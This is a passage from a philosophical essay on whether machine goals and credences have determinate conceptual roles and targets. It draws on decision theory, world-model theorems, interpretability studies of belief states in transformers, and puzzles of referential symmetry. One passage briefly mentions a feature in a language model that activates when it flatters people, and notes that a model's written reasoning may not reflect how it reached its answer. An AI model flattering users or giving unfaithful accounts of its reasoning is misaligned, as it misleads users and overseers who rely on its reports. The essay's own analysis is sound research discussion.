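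The pair becomes unique, apart from the unit and zero of desirability, if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If c is positive, some proposition is then bad enough to make 1 + c × des(A) negative, and if c is negative, some proposition is good enough to do so. That leaves only c = 0, which changes nothing. An agent with limited utilities, like the controller's, which run from −0.2 to 1, can't meet this condition. It is also hard to say which agents would, because a scale with a limit in only one direction can always be converted into one with limits in both, so having no limit needn't mean that anything is extremely good or bad. Broome finds Jeffrey's test for preferences with no limit in either direction "intuitively opaque".

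### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Leonard Savage's theory, which economists use more often, appears to avoid the problem. Savage separates the states an agent is uncertain about from the outcomes it cares about and finds the agent's credences by offering it the same prize on different states. Suppose the controller accepts tokens and is indifferent between getting a token if the tank holds water and getting one if it doesn't. Savage would conclude that its credence in W is 0.5.

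This assumes that a token is worth the same to the controller in both cases. But if tokens buy refills, a token might be worth twice as much when the tank has no water. The controller could then have a credence of 2/3 in W and still be indifferent, since 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2. The earlier betting argument for the probability axioms relied on a similar assumption, that a payment of 1 is worth the same whatever the tank holds.

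Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that the problem is general. Suppose p(s) is the agent's credence in a state s and u(x) is the utility of a prize x. Let q be any other credence function that gives every state some positive probability. Then

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(x)].

The expression in square brackets is a new utility for the prize, which now depends on the state. The products are the same, so every option keeps its expected utility and the agent makes the same choices. These choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms on either description. So the agent's choices determine only the product of credence and utility for each prize in each state. In Jeffrey's theory we could vary one number, c, whereas here we can replace the credences with any others, provided none is zero.

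Baccelli illustrates this with payments in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. Which currency we use is only a convention, but someone's choices seem to reveal a credence of 1/2 if we describe her prizes in one currency and 1/3 if we describe them in the other.

Savage's followers can describe outcomes more precisely, so that "a token when the tank has no water" and "a token when the tank has water" are different outcomes. But his theory also requires, for each outcome, an action that produces it in every state. No action can give the controller "a token when the tank has no water" in a state where the tank is full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar difficulty with an action that brings everyone total bliss even if a meteor has wiped out the human race.

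One response Baccelli discusses is Jacques Drèze's suggestion that we can identify an agent's credence in something only if the agent can influence it. The controller can influence what the tank holds by refilling it, but in Jeffrey's theory that isn't enough to identify its credence. Suppose the controller has not yet taken a reading and has credence 0.5 that it will order a refill. We can transform its credences and utilities together so that its credence in water supposing a refill rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and it will still prefer refilling to leaving the tank alone. Baccelli argues that agents who don't maximise expected utility are less exposed to the problem, but this doesn't help with the controller, because it maximises expected utility.

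### Looking inside the machine

The simplest reply is that credences are real internal states, and preferences are only one source of evidence about them. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* distinguishes measuring belief through relations among beliefs from measuring it through the choices that beliefs and desires produce together. The non-uniqueness results are a problem only for the second approach. Several critics of Savage and Jeffrey have also pointed out that an agent we can represent as having certain credences need not actually have them.

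Joyce takes this side and thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire. He supplements Bolker's preference ranking with a separate ranking of propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. If both rankings satisfy his axioms, the credences are unique, and the desirabilities are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. The controller treats W and K as equally likely, and this one comparison is enough to choose between the transformed pairs. The transformation keeps K at 0.5 and changes W to 0.5 × (1 + 0.5c), so the two remain equal only if c is 0.

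If we can open the controller, we don't need Joyce's ranking either. The machine stores 0.5 as its credence in W, multiplies it by utilities, and updates it when a reading arrives. A second controller might store a transformed pair, with refills included, and always make the same choices. By the extended definition of role, W would have different roles in the two machines, which we could learn by looking at what they store but not by watching what they do.

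Other machines may have nothing corresponding to a credence in W. For example, a third engineer might multiply the original credences by the utilities in advance and store only the products.

| Action | If the tank now holds water | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Refill it | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |

The machine adds up each row and takes the action with the larger total. Before any reading, the totals are 0.75 for refilling and 0.5 for leaving the tank alone, so it refills. After a clear reading, it multiplies the first column by 0.9 and the second by 0.2. The totals become about 0.41 for refilling and 0.45 for leaving the tank alone, so it does not refill. After a cloudy reading, it multiplies the columns by 0.1 and 0.8, and refills. It always acts as the original controller does, but never stores or calculates a credence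 in W.

The equal products in the second row imply that the machine has equal credence in W and not-W only if a refill is worth the same whatever the tank held before, and state-dependent utility calls that assumption into question. For this machine it seems better to say that the role factor of its goal is fixed only up to a change in the pair. The machine has a definite preference between its actions and definite sensor figures of 0.9 and 0.2, but there is no further fact about how confident it is of W.

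With this second reply, we lose little if we only want to predict the machine's choices, but more if we want to learn from the machine. The engineer who read 0.82 off the first controller's display could adopt it as her own credence, but the third machine has no such figure to display. If she chose the pair whose credences best match how often tanks like this one hold water, her choice would depend on the machine's surroundings, so it wouldn't belong to a narrow role factor. Choosing this way would also make every such machine look well informed.

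So the first reply seems right for an agent that stores credences and utilities separately, and the second for one that doesn't. Whether trained systems store them separately is an empirical question.

### Two definitions of a goal

Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), gives two definitions of an agent's beliefs and goals. Both start with a world model (p, T), in which p describes the hidden states and the observations they produce, and T describes how the agent's actions change those states. For the controller, p contains 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and T contains 0.95. The agent's belief at a given time is its probability distribution over the hidden states. After a clear reading, for example, the controller assigns probability 0.82 to water.

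The first definition takes the goal to be a utility function u(τ), where τ is a whole history of hidden states, observations and actions. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, so a credence-utility pair describes it. The controller fits this definition easily. Because τ includes the hidden states, the controller's utility can depend on W, which it never observes.

The second definition comes from theoretical neuroscience and writes the goal as a probability distribution g over observations. In Levine's phrase, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true." The agent still needs two sets of numbers, even though both are probabilities, because g has to be separate from what the agent actually expects. A machine that wants clear readings might have g(clear) = 0.73 while its model gives a clear reading a probability of only 0.55. If it used its own predictions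 as g, it would look for the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark and quiet room.

The formula u(τ) = Σ log g(xₜ), where xₜ is the observation at time t, translates a goal distribution g into a utility function u. With g(clear) = 0.73 and g(cloudy) = 0.27, a clear reading is worth about 1 more than a cloudy one, so u is the utility function of the machine in the earlier table whose goal is a clear reading. No distribution over observations could express the original controller's goal, because it would give a clear reading the same value whether or not the tank holds water. To express that goal, we would have to define g over hidden states instead.

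The agent in the second definition also values information for its own sake. It chooses the policy with the lowest score on

Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ),

where zₜ is the hidden state and I(zₜ; xₜ) measures how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about it. This can change what it does. Suppose the machine that wants a clear reading is choosing whether to refill before its next reading, at the usual cost of 0.2. Without the information term, refilling is worth 0.865 − 0.2 = 0.665 and leaving the tank alone is worth 0.55, so it refills. But a reading from the old contents would provide about 0.28 units of information, against 0.06 after a refill, when the machine would already be nearly sure of water. The totals are then about 0.83 for leaving the tank alone and 0.73 for refilling, so it waits. Two machines can therefore share a world model and have equivalent values for observations,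 yet act differently because one of them also wants to learn. A complete role factor would have to include that.

Levine also describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt on recovering an agent's world model from its behaviour when we already know its utility. The theorem covers agents that keep choosing well when we alter their environment and tell them how. The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose we tell the original controller that we have filled the tank with water with probability α. It refills the tank if α is below 0.75 and leaves it alone if α is above. If we know that water is worth 1 and a refill costs 0.2, we can infer that the controller gives a refill a 0.95 chance of bringing water. If we don't know the cost, the same switching point fits a chance of 0.85 and a cost of 0.1 equally well.

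The theorem applies only where the agent's decision doesn't change the things its utility depends on, so it doesn't strictly cover refills. A companion result covers agents that pursue goals over several steps. Levine adds that the theorem recovers the model implied by the agent's choices, but doesn't establish that the agent represents that model internally. The controller that stores only products might not represent it. Given the original utilities, its choices imply a credence of 0.5 in W, but nothing inside the machine has that value as its credence.

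## Whether trained systems have credences of the required kind

The machine that stores only products of credence and utility acts sensibly without having any credence in W, so sensible behaviour doesn't guarantee that a machine has the role factor Field describes. To have it, a machine needs a coherent credence in every sentence on every supposition. An engineer can build a small controller that meets this condition, but a neural network gets its numbers from training, and we have to find out whether any of them amount to credences.

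### Ideal and actual reasoning

Block leaves open whether roles should describe ideal or actual reasoning. If a fault made the controller commit the gambler's fallacy, a description of its actual reasoning would give W a new role, but an ideal description would keep W's role the same and count the fault as a mistake.

The ideal description seems better, but we can give it only because the engineer's design specifies what the credences should have been. A trained network has no such design. If we know what process produced its training data, we can instead calculate which credences would best predict the data and measure how far the network's credences are from them. If we don't know the process, it is much less clear which ideal the network falls short of.

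Block also thinks Field obviously has some causal account in mind, in which new evidence changes an agent's degrees of belief. If so, the states we call a machine's credences should respond to evidence and affect what the machine does next, and it isn't enough that we can calculate suitable numbers from its state.

### Storing credences and calculating them

An agent needs Harman's billion conditional probabilities only if it stores a separate number for each combination of evidence. Suppose the tank has thirty clarity sensors, and their readings are independent given what the tank holds. The controller needs its initial credence in W and two figures for each sensor, or 61 numbers in all. If twenty sensors read clear and ten read cloudy, it multiplies the odds on water by 4.5 for each clear reading and by 1/8 for each cloudy one. Starting from even odds, it gets about 10,800 to 1. It can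 calculate the odds for any other combination in the same way.

Bayesian networks, which Levine describes, make this saving more generally. Each variable has a few "parents", the variables it directly depends on, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. A network of 30 two-valued variables, each with at most three parents, needs no more than 30 × 8 = 240 numbers.

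An agent like this has a billion conditional credences only in the sense that it can work out any one of them. That seems to be enough, since we allow the same for people. Chalmers distinguishes dispositional attitudes, such as your belief that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep, from occurrent ones, which are currently active. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights (the numbers fixed by training) would encode the dispositional attitudes and the activations (the numbers computed for a particular input) the occurrent ones. Most of Field's conditional credences would have to be dispositional.

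Calculation can also take a lot of computing power, though. To apply Bayes's rule, an agent divides by the total probability of what it has observed, which is a sum over every possible hidden state. That sum has two terms for one tank, but over a billion for thirty tanks connected by pipes, unless the layout of the pipes allows a shortcut. Agents with limited computing power have to approximate it, so their credences may differ from the ideal ones even when their stored numbers are perfect.

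### Equivalences nobody has proved yet

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, relaxes the requirement that logically equivalent sentences always have the same role. In Levine's summary, the agent prices each sentence of arithmetic daily, like a share, while a slow process of deduction turns up new theorems. The one condition is that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits by trading against these prices.

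Suppose A and B are equivalent, but nobody has proved it by day 10. The agent may price A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, so they have different roles on that day. Once the proof appears, a trader can buy A and sell B. If the gap never closed, she could repeat the trade and her profits would grow without limit, so the two prices must converge.

This is weaker than Stalnaker's condition on bets. On a particular day, the prices may break the product rule for "and", so this agent would use "and" exactly as Field describes only in the long run. Sentences would also come to share a role through further calculation, without any new observation. I think these drawbacks are worth accepting for an agent that reasons about long formulas or other programs, but accepting them means revising Field's theory.

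### Recovering a world model from what an agent does

For many trained agents, we can observe what they do more easily than we can interpret what they store. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve enough goals must have learned how its actions change its surroundings. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
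- The agent can see which state it is in, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, each of which is to be in certain states, or take certain actions, now, next or eventually. A goal may also offer alternatives, so that achieving any one of them is enough.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

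The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose the controller can see what is in the tank and can drain it. We give it the goal of refilling the empty tank a hundred times, with two ways to succeed. If it starts by flashing a red light, it succeeds if at most k of the refills bring water. If it starts with a green light, it succeeds if more than k do. Each refill has a 0.95 chance of bringing water, so when k is 94, the controller should choose green, which has a 0.62 chance of success. When k is 95, it should choose red, which has a 0.56 chance. The controller never has to report a probability, because we infer the figure of 0.95 from seeing it switch at 95 out of 100.

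If p is the true probability of some result of an action, then the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.95, a perfect agent and goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.03. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent would need goals about ten times as long for the same accuracy. The limit is less useful for rare events. If p is 0.001, the error could be over four times p, so a very capable agent might not have learned about unlikely possibilities such as XYZ in the mains. Such suppositions may be the only ones that distinguish the role of "water" from that of "H2O".

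By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent aims only at the immediate result of its next action, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. The agent's choices may show which action makes a result more likely, but not how likely that action makes it.

They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

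The theorem avoids the earlier problem of trading credence against utility, because the experimenter sets the goal. But it recovers the true probabilities of the environment, and we can infer the agent's credences from these only because a competent agent can't be far wrong. Richens and colleagues also give a version for an agent that does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, for which the procedure returns that model. This is closer to what Field needs, but it assumes that the agent has a model. The original version, like Richens and Everitt's theorem, doesn't establish that the agent uses one. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would pass the test, but it might contain no state that worked as a credence.

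The theorem also concerns role and not reference, because the experimenters decide which state counts as "the tank holds water" and how to present it to the agent as a goal. If we ran the procedure on the Twin Earth copy and gave the same label to a tank of XYZ, we would get 0.95 again, and neither machine's choices would show whether the figure was about water or XYZ.

The original result doesn't cover hidden states, such as the contents of the controller's tank. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends it to agents that see their surroundings imperfectly and choose partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals used in the proof require an informed choice only at the first step. After that, acting at random works as well as any other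 way of acting, since the agent is under no time pressure. To make the first choice well, the agent has to know which alternative is more likely.

Cifuentes points out that this depends on stating goals in terms of real states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals concern only observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. So the theorem applies to a machine that has to put water in the tank, but gives no such guarantee for one that only has to get clear readings. We can't use the theorem to find out which goal a machine has.

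### Belief states inside neural networks

To find out whether a network has states that work like credences, we have to look inside it. Researchers have done this with hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One of them repeats the pattern 0, 1, then a random digit. An observer who has seen only 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. If she has seen only 1 then 0, she thinks the process is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if she saw 0 then 1, and has a 0.75 probability of being 1 if she saw 1 then 0. So the observer's *belief state*, her probability for each hidden state given what she has seen, contains more than her prediction of the next symbol.

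Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one to predict the next symbol produced by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief state is a set of three probabilities, one for each hidden state, and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the network's 64 activations to these points, and the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the mapped points all collapsed to the centre.

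A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). The R² for next-symbol predictions was only 0.31. A network that tracked only those predictions would have merged the belief states that shared one. The researchers had to combine the activations from all the network's layers to get this result, because the final layer didn't preserve the distinctions between those states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

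Trained networks also seem to learn the more compact representation that answers Harman. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent three-state processes at once and combined their outputs into a single symbol. A belief state for the whole system needs 242 dimensions, because there are 3⁵ = 243 joint states, but five separate belief states need only 10. The data did not label the five parts. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations fell to about 10. A network that tracked the joint state would have needed 135 by the same measure.

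The saving can distort conditional credences. Suppose two tanks fill from one main, so that either both hold water or neither does, and a network tracks each tank separately. Its credence that each tank holds water can be 0.5, which is correct, but its credence that the second holds water given that the first does will also be 0.5, when it should be 1. When the researchers added dependencies that separate representations of the parts couldn't capture, their networks still learned separate representations first, and only gradually added dimensions to improve their predictions. So a network partway through training could have the right credence in every simple sentence and still give those sentences the wrong conceptual roles.

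These networks were small, and their training data came from the processes that the researchers tested. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open language models trained on ordinary data. They gave each language model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and examined its activations over the last 5,000. They used 40 of these processes and designed 30 of them for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. For each combination of language model and process, the best R² for a linear map from activations to belief states was between 0.83 and 0.99. Maps fitted to shuffled or random belief states did extremely badly.

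A map like this might pick up information that the model doesn't use. Chalmers distinguishes two conditions that philosophers have used to say what an internal state represents. One concerns the information the state carries, and the other concerns what the system does with that information. Balcells and colleagues tested the second by overwriting the part of the activations that encoded the belief state. The model's predictions stayed about as good when the new values suited the text, and became much worse when the new values encoded an unrelated belief state. This effect on predictions is the sort of causal role that Block thought Field must intend.

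The models' predictions match an ideal observer's less closely. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that the study examines most closely, typically predicted about as accurately as a method that uses only the last three to five letters. On 10 of the 20 processes from two of the four families, Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model by effective size, did no better than a method that uses only the last letter. In most cases, the researchers could get better predictions from a model's internal activations than from its output. So even here there are two candidates for the model's credences, those that its activations encode and those that govern its output, and the ones in the activations are closer to the ideal.

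The experiments cover only a small part of Field's definition. We can get a model's credence given that certain letters come next by adding those letters to the text, but we can't do the same for a hidden state, because no letter identifies it. The researchers also knew in advance what the hidden states were. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a way to look for similar structures in pretrained models without that knowledge, and a test to distinguish real mixtures of hidden states from patterns that only look like them. For ordinary text, though, nobody has a list of the hidden states or the correct probabilities to compare with a model's.

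### What a language model writes and what it gives credence to

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. As Levine explains, multiplying its probabilities for each successive word (or part of a word) gives a probability for a whole text. Suppose that after some prompt a model has a probability of 0.002 of writing "the tank holds water" and 0.0001 of writing "the tank doesn't hold water". If these were its credences in W and not-W, they would have to sum to 1. They don't, because the model might write many other sentences instead. The model may also be more likely to write "the salt and the pepper have run out" than "the pepper and the salt have run out", although the order of the conjuncts can't affect a credence. Its text probabilities do obey the axioms if we treat them as credences about what comes next in a text. Chalmers finds it a tricky question whether a language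 model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

We might instead ask the model whether the tank holds water and take its probability of answering "yes", or ask it for a number, or offer it a choice of bets. If the three methods disagree, Field's definition doesn't determine which one measures the credence.

We can at least test whether one method gives coherent results. For example, we could describe the tank and the clarity sensor to a model and ask for its credence in water, and for the chance of a clear reading with and without water. In a fresh conversation, we would add that the sensor reads clear and ask about water again. If the model first answered 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, it should now answer about 0.82. An answer of 0.9 would suggest that it had confused the chance of water given a clear reading with the chance of a clear reading given water. We could also reword W,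 and check whether the model chooses a refill at a cost of 0.2 exactly when its stated credence in W is below 0.75. The examples would have to include everyday subjects, because a model that recognises an exercise in probability may do the sums correctly without having coherent credences about the weather or the news.

Some evidence suggests that language models fall short of this standard. Richens and colleagues (2025) cite tests by Raman and colleagues (2024) for the claim that most systems of the time didn't satisfy strong axioms of rational choice like Savage's. More recent models may do better, so the claim needs fresh tests. But it is a reason not to assume that we can use decision theory to infer a model's credences and utilities from its choices.

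Experiments on editing what a model has learned point to a different problem. Chalmers describes work from 2022 in which Kevin Meng and colleagues found the part of the language model GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered that part so that the model answered "Rome", and the model then gave suitable related answers, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A coherent agent that became confident that the tower was in Rome would also change its credences about which towers Rome has. GPT-J is old, but the case shows why even several correct answers don't establish that a sentence has a role of Field's kind. We have to check how the model uses the sentence on many suppositions.

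A model's answer can also depend on how someone asks the question. Chalmers suggests that such a model makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief about the matter. He compares this to Eric Schwitzgebel's "in-between believing", in which people lack a definite belief but may have one relative to a context. We could adapt Field's definition by assigning credences to a model together with a particular prompt. That seems reasonable for short tasks, but "water" could then have different conceptual roles for the same model in different conversations.

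### Finding the goal as well

Even if we knew all of a model's credences, we could not infer its goal from them, as we saw with the two controllers that had opposite preferences. Chalmers proposes a long-term project he calls "thought logging", which would list a system's important attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. For the controller, a log would include its utility for W as well as its credence of 0.82.

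Existing methods are much better at identifying credences than goals. To train a map from activations to belief states, Balcells and colleagues needed the right answer for each text, which they could calculate. For a goal, we usually have no independent record of the right answer. Chalmers makes this point about both goals and probabilities, and the hidden Markov experiments avoid the problem for probabilities only by using a process that the experimenters control. Other methods search for features of a network's activity without specifying them in advance, but they don't always find concepts. One feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people. It might belong to a concept of flattery or a goal of flattering, or it might just accompany a habit. We can't settle this by asking the model, because the reasoning it writes out may not match the process that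 produced its answer.

According to Chalmers, we can use the principle that a system with a goal tends to do what would achieve it if its beliefs were true. He thinks this is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, and would apply it to machines in a sense that doesn't require a mind. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in this sense. The principle connects goals to credences, but we can't use it to work out both from behaviour, for the reasons we saw with Jeffrey's and Savage's theories. It is most useful when we have already found the credences some other way.

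So the answer to Block's question depends on the machine. For the original controller, the ideal role of W is the one its program calculates. For a network that tracks a hidden Markov process, we can define the ideal exactly and treat the network's departures from it as errors of known size, though these may matter for some comparisons between agents. The agents in the world-model theorem have to be nearly right about the common effects of their actions, but we may be unable to say that they store credences about those effects.

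A language model using everyday sentences is the hardest case. We could describe it by the coherent credences closest to its answers, but different prompts and ways of asking may lead to different sets of credences. Choosing one set as the ideal would hide these differences, which could affect what the model does. If someone gives the model the goal of keeping water in a tank, I think we should describe that goal's role only for the kinds of prompts and situations in which we have tested the model.

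## What the credences leave open about the target

Even if an agent's credences are complete and coherent, knowing all of its credences and utilities may not be enough to determine the target of its goal. Different surroundings may contain different candidates for the target, or the agent's credences may treat two candidates alike. The goal may also fit several links in one causal chain, or the agent's theory of the world may treat two quantities as one.

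### The same numbers in different surroundings

The tank controllers on Earth and Twin Earth have the same credences and utilities, so any difference between their targets must come from something else. Whether later evidence could distinguish H2O from XYZ depends on what the controllers' models predict about each liquid.

Suppose both controllers have credence 0.01 in M, the sentence "the mains deliver XYZ", and credence 0.99 that the mains deliver H2O. We give each a chemical probe that reads positive with probability 0.99 in H2O and 0.02 in XYZ, so a negative reading is 98 times as probable if M is true as if M is false. On Twin Earth, one negative reading raises the odds on M from 1 to 99 to almost even, and a second, if the probe's errors are independent, raises the credence in M to 0.99. On Earth, the probe will probably read positive and the credence in M will fall. The controllers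 are then no longer duplicates, and each has good evidence about which liquid its mains deliver.

Neither controller has learned from the probe alone whether that liquid satisfies its goal. What each concludes depends on its credence in W supposing M. If this was 0.9, the controller on Twin Earth carries on much as before. If it was 0, the controller concludes that its tank holds no water and probably never did. So the evidence bears on the goal only through a conditional credence that the controller already had. The same question arises for M, since the controller's only connection to XYZ as such is through the probe.

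Later evidence can't distinguish between the candidates if every observation the controller could make is equally probable on both. Without the probe, a clear reading is as likely with XYZ as with H2O, so the credence in M stays at 0.01 however many readings the controller gets. The original controller couldn't use the probe because it has no sentence about XYZ. An engineer could add one, but she would have to choose a value for P(W|M), and by choosing 0.9 or 0 she would be setting the goal rather than discovering what it had been.

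The tests don't settle what the two controllers want, though a critic might say that both simply want whatever passes. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes a tradition on which a concept supplies a necessary and sufficient condition for falling under it. For philosophers who tied meaning to verification, it ideally also supplied a way of recognising what falls under it. That view is more plausible for a machine with one sensor than for a person. But the controller's own model allows that the tank may hold something else when the sensor reads clear, so W can't just mean that the test comes out clear. The critic could instead propose a broader target, any clear liquid from the mains, but the controller's numbers fit that no better than they fit H2O.

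### Left and right

Another controller looks after two sealed tanks with identical valves. Let *Left* be the sentence "the left tank is full" and *Right* the sentence "the right tank is full". The controller has credence 0.3 that both tanks are full, 0.3 that neither is, and 0.2 in each of the other two cases. Its credence in each sentence is therefore 0.5, or 0.6 supposing the other is true. It gives each valve a 0.95 chance of filling its tank. If we swap "left" and "right" in every sentence, every conditional credence stays the same, so the swap is a structure-preserving map from the controller's language to itself.

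Suppose two agents have these credences, but one assigns a utility of 1 to Left and the other assigns it to Right. For the first agent, Left has a desirability of 1 and Right has 0.6, because a full right tank is evidence that the left one is full. For the second, the figures are reversed. Swapping Left and Right turns all of one agent's credences and utilities into the other's. Their goals therefore have the same role factor under the extended definition of role, but the goals conflict if there is only enough water for one tank.

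Both candidate referents are tanks in the same room, so the example doesn't need a Twin Earth. An engineer might have the plans of the building and a printout of one agent's credences and utilities, in which the tanks are labelled "variable 1" and "variable 2". She could work out that the agent wants one tank full and cares about the other only as evidence about the first, but she couldn't calculate from the printout which tank in the building the agent wants full.

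Field discusses a similar case in mathematics. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and swapping them throughout a true equation of ordinary complex arithmetic gives another true equation. For example, (2 + i)(1 + 3i) = −1 + 7i, and (2 − i)(1 − 3i) = −1 − 7i. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), Field considers foreigners who write "/" and "\" for the two roots. Nothing in their arithmetic determines whether "/" is our i or our −i. He says it would seem "grossly chauvinistic" to suppose that we can single out one root and nobody else can. So our own "i" looks indeterminate as well.

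Field argues that we can't keep indeterminacy out of our own language by saying that the word "refers" applies determinately to our terms but not to foreign ones, even if we don't claim that our terms are any better. "Refers" is one of our words, and this proposal makes its application to foreign terms indeterminate.

*An i for an i* suggests that "i" works like a parameter in a proof. A mathematician can write "let a be one of the roots" and reason about a without saying which root it is. This fits arithmetic well, because any result she gets will hold for the other root once she swaps them. But if the agent's goal worked like a parameter, either tank would do as long as the agent kept to the same one, whereas an owner whose pump draws only from the left tank needs the agent to choose that one.

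Adding more structure to break the symmetry can leave a similar symmetry in place. Wenzel (2010), in *Frege, the Complex Numbers, and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, observes that we can tell i from −i algebraically inside the quaternions, a larger system of numbers, but that a similar problem appears there. The quaternions also contain j and k, which are square roots of −1 too. We can tell i from −i because i times j is k, while −i times j is −k. But if we change the signs of i and k together, all the rules of multiplication still hold. Similarly, it doesn't help to give the agent credences about a lamp over each tank that lights when the tank is full, because we can swap the lamps along with the tanks.

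A difference between the tanks does help. If the agent gives the left valve a 0.95 chance of working and the right valve 0.90, the swap no longer preserves its credences, so Left and Right have different roles. The engineer can then look for the better valve in the building. But in a mirror-image building, where the better valve is on the right, the same printout would fit the right-hand tank, which is the earlier problem about surroundings again.

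Wenzel concludes that we always rely on some background to tell such things apart. For the tanks, the obvious background is the wire from the agent's output for variable 1 to a particular valve. The two roots of −1 have no such wire, so the tanks seem the easier case. But the wire is not part of the agent's credences, and two agents with identical programs could have that output wired to different valves.

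The difficulty also arises outside neatly symmetrical cases. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers (2021) says that one can easily permute the contents of many representations while preserving all their roles in inference and rational action. He thinks this is partly why theories that based all content on such roles made little progress, and he favours giving perceptual representations their content in some other way first.

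But a permutation affects the target only if it changes the truth condition of the whole goal sentence. Suppose we interpret "the left tank" as denoting the right tank and "the right tank" as denoting the left one, and interpret "is full" as applying to a tank exactly when the *other* tank is full. The words now refer to different things, but "the left tank is full" is true in the same circumstances as before, so the agent meets its goal under the same conditions.

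### Rotating the hidden variables

Tanks allow just one swap, but some learned models have a continuous range of equivalent forms. Suppose a model explains a list of measurements x by a list of hidden factors z, with

x = Az.

The factors are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The matrix A, a table of numbers, gives the effect of each factor on each measurement. Now let Q be any rotation of the factors, and define z′ = Qz and A′ = AQ⁻¹. Then

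A′z′ = AQ⁻¹Qz = Az = x.

The distribution of z is the same in every direction, so z′ also consists of independent standard normal factors. The two models therefore give the same probability to every possible set of measurements, and no amount of data can favour one over the other.

For example, suppose there are two measurements, with x₁ = 2z₁ and x₂ = z₂. A rotation of 45 degrees gives an equivalent model whose first factor is z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. One agent uses the original model and another uses the rotated one, and each has the goal "maximise the first latent variable". They can choose between two actions:

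| Action | Change in z₁ | Change in z₁′ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Raise x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 2 | 0.5 | 1.77 |

The first agent takes the first action and the second agent takes the second, although they agree about every measurement. If we rotate the original model by 180 degrees instead, its first factor becomes −z₁, so an agent that maximises that factor will minimise z₁.

We can avoid the conflict by translating the goal along with the factors. In the rotated model, z₁ is (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2, and an agent that maximises this combination will act just like the first agent. An instruction such as "maximise the first latent variable" still has no fixed meaning across equivalent models, although the rotation doesn't make an agent's behaviour indefinite once it has settled on one set of factors.

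Stronger assumptions about the factors also reduce the freedom. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are still independent, but each is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the new factors are no longer independent, because when one is 0 the other can't be. Requiring independence therefore rules out that rotation. But we can still exchange the factors or reverse their signs, which leaves the same kind of ambiguity as with the tanks and the roots of −1.

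Hidden factors, or latent variables, may not stand for anything. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 passage in which the statistician Brian Everitt complains that researchers name their factors and then treat them as real. He holds that a latent variable contains nothing beyond the observed variables and what the model specifies, so "verbal ability" is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests. But he allows that a latent variable may serve as the working equivalent of something in a scientist's theory.

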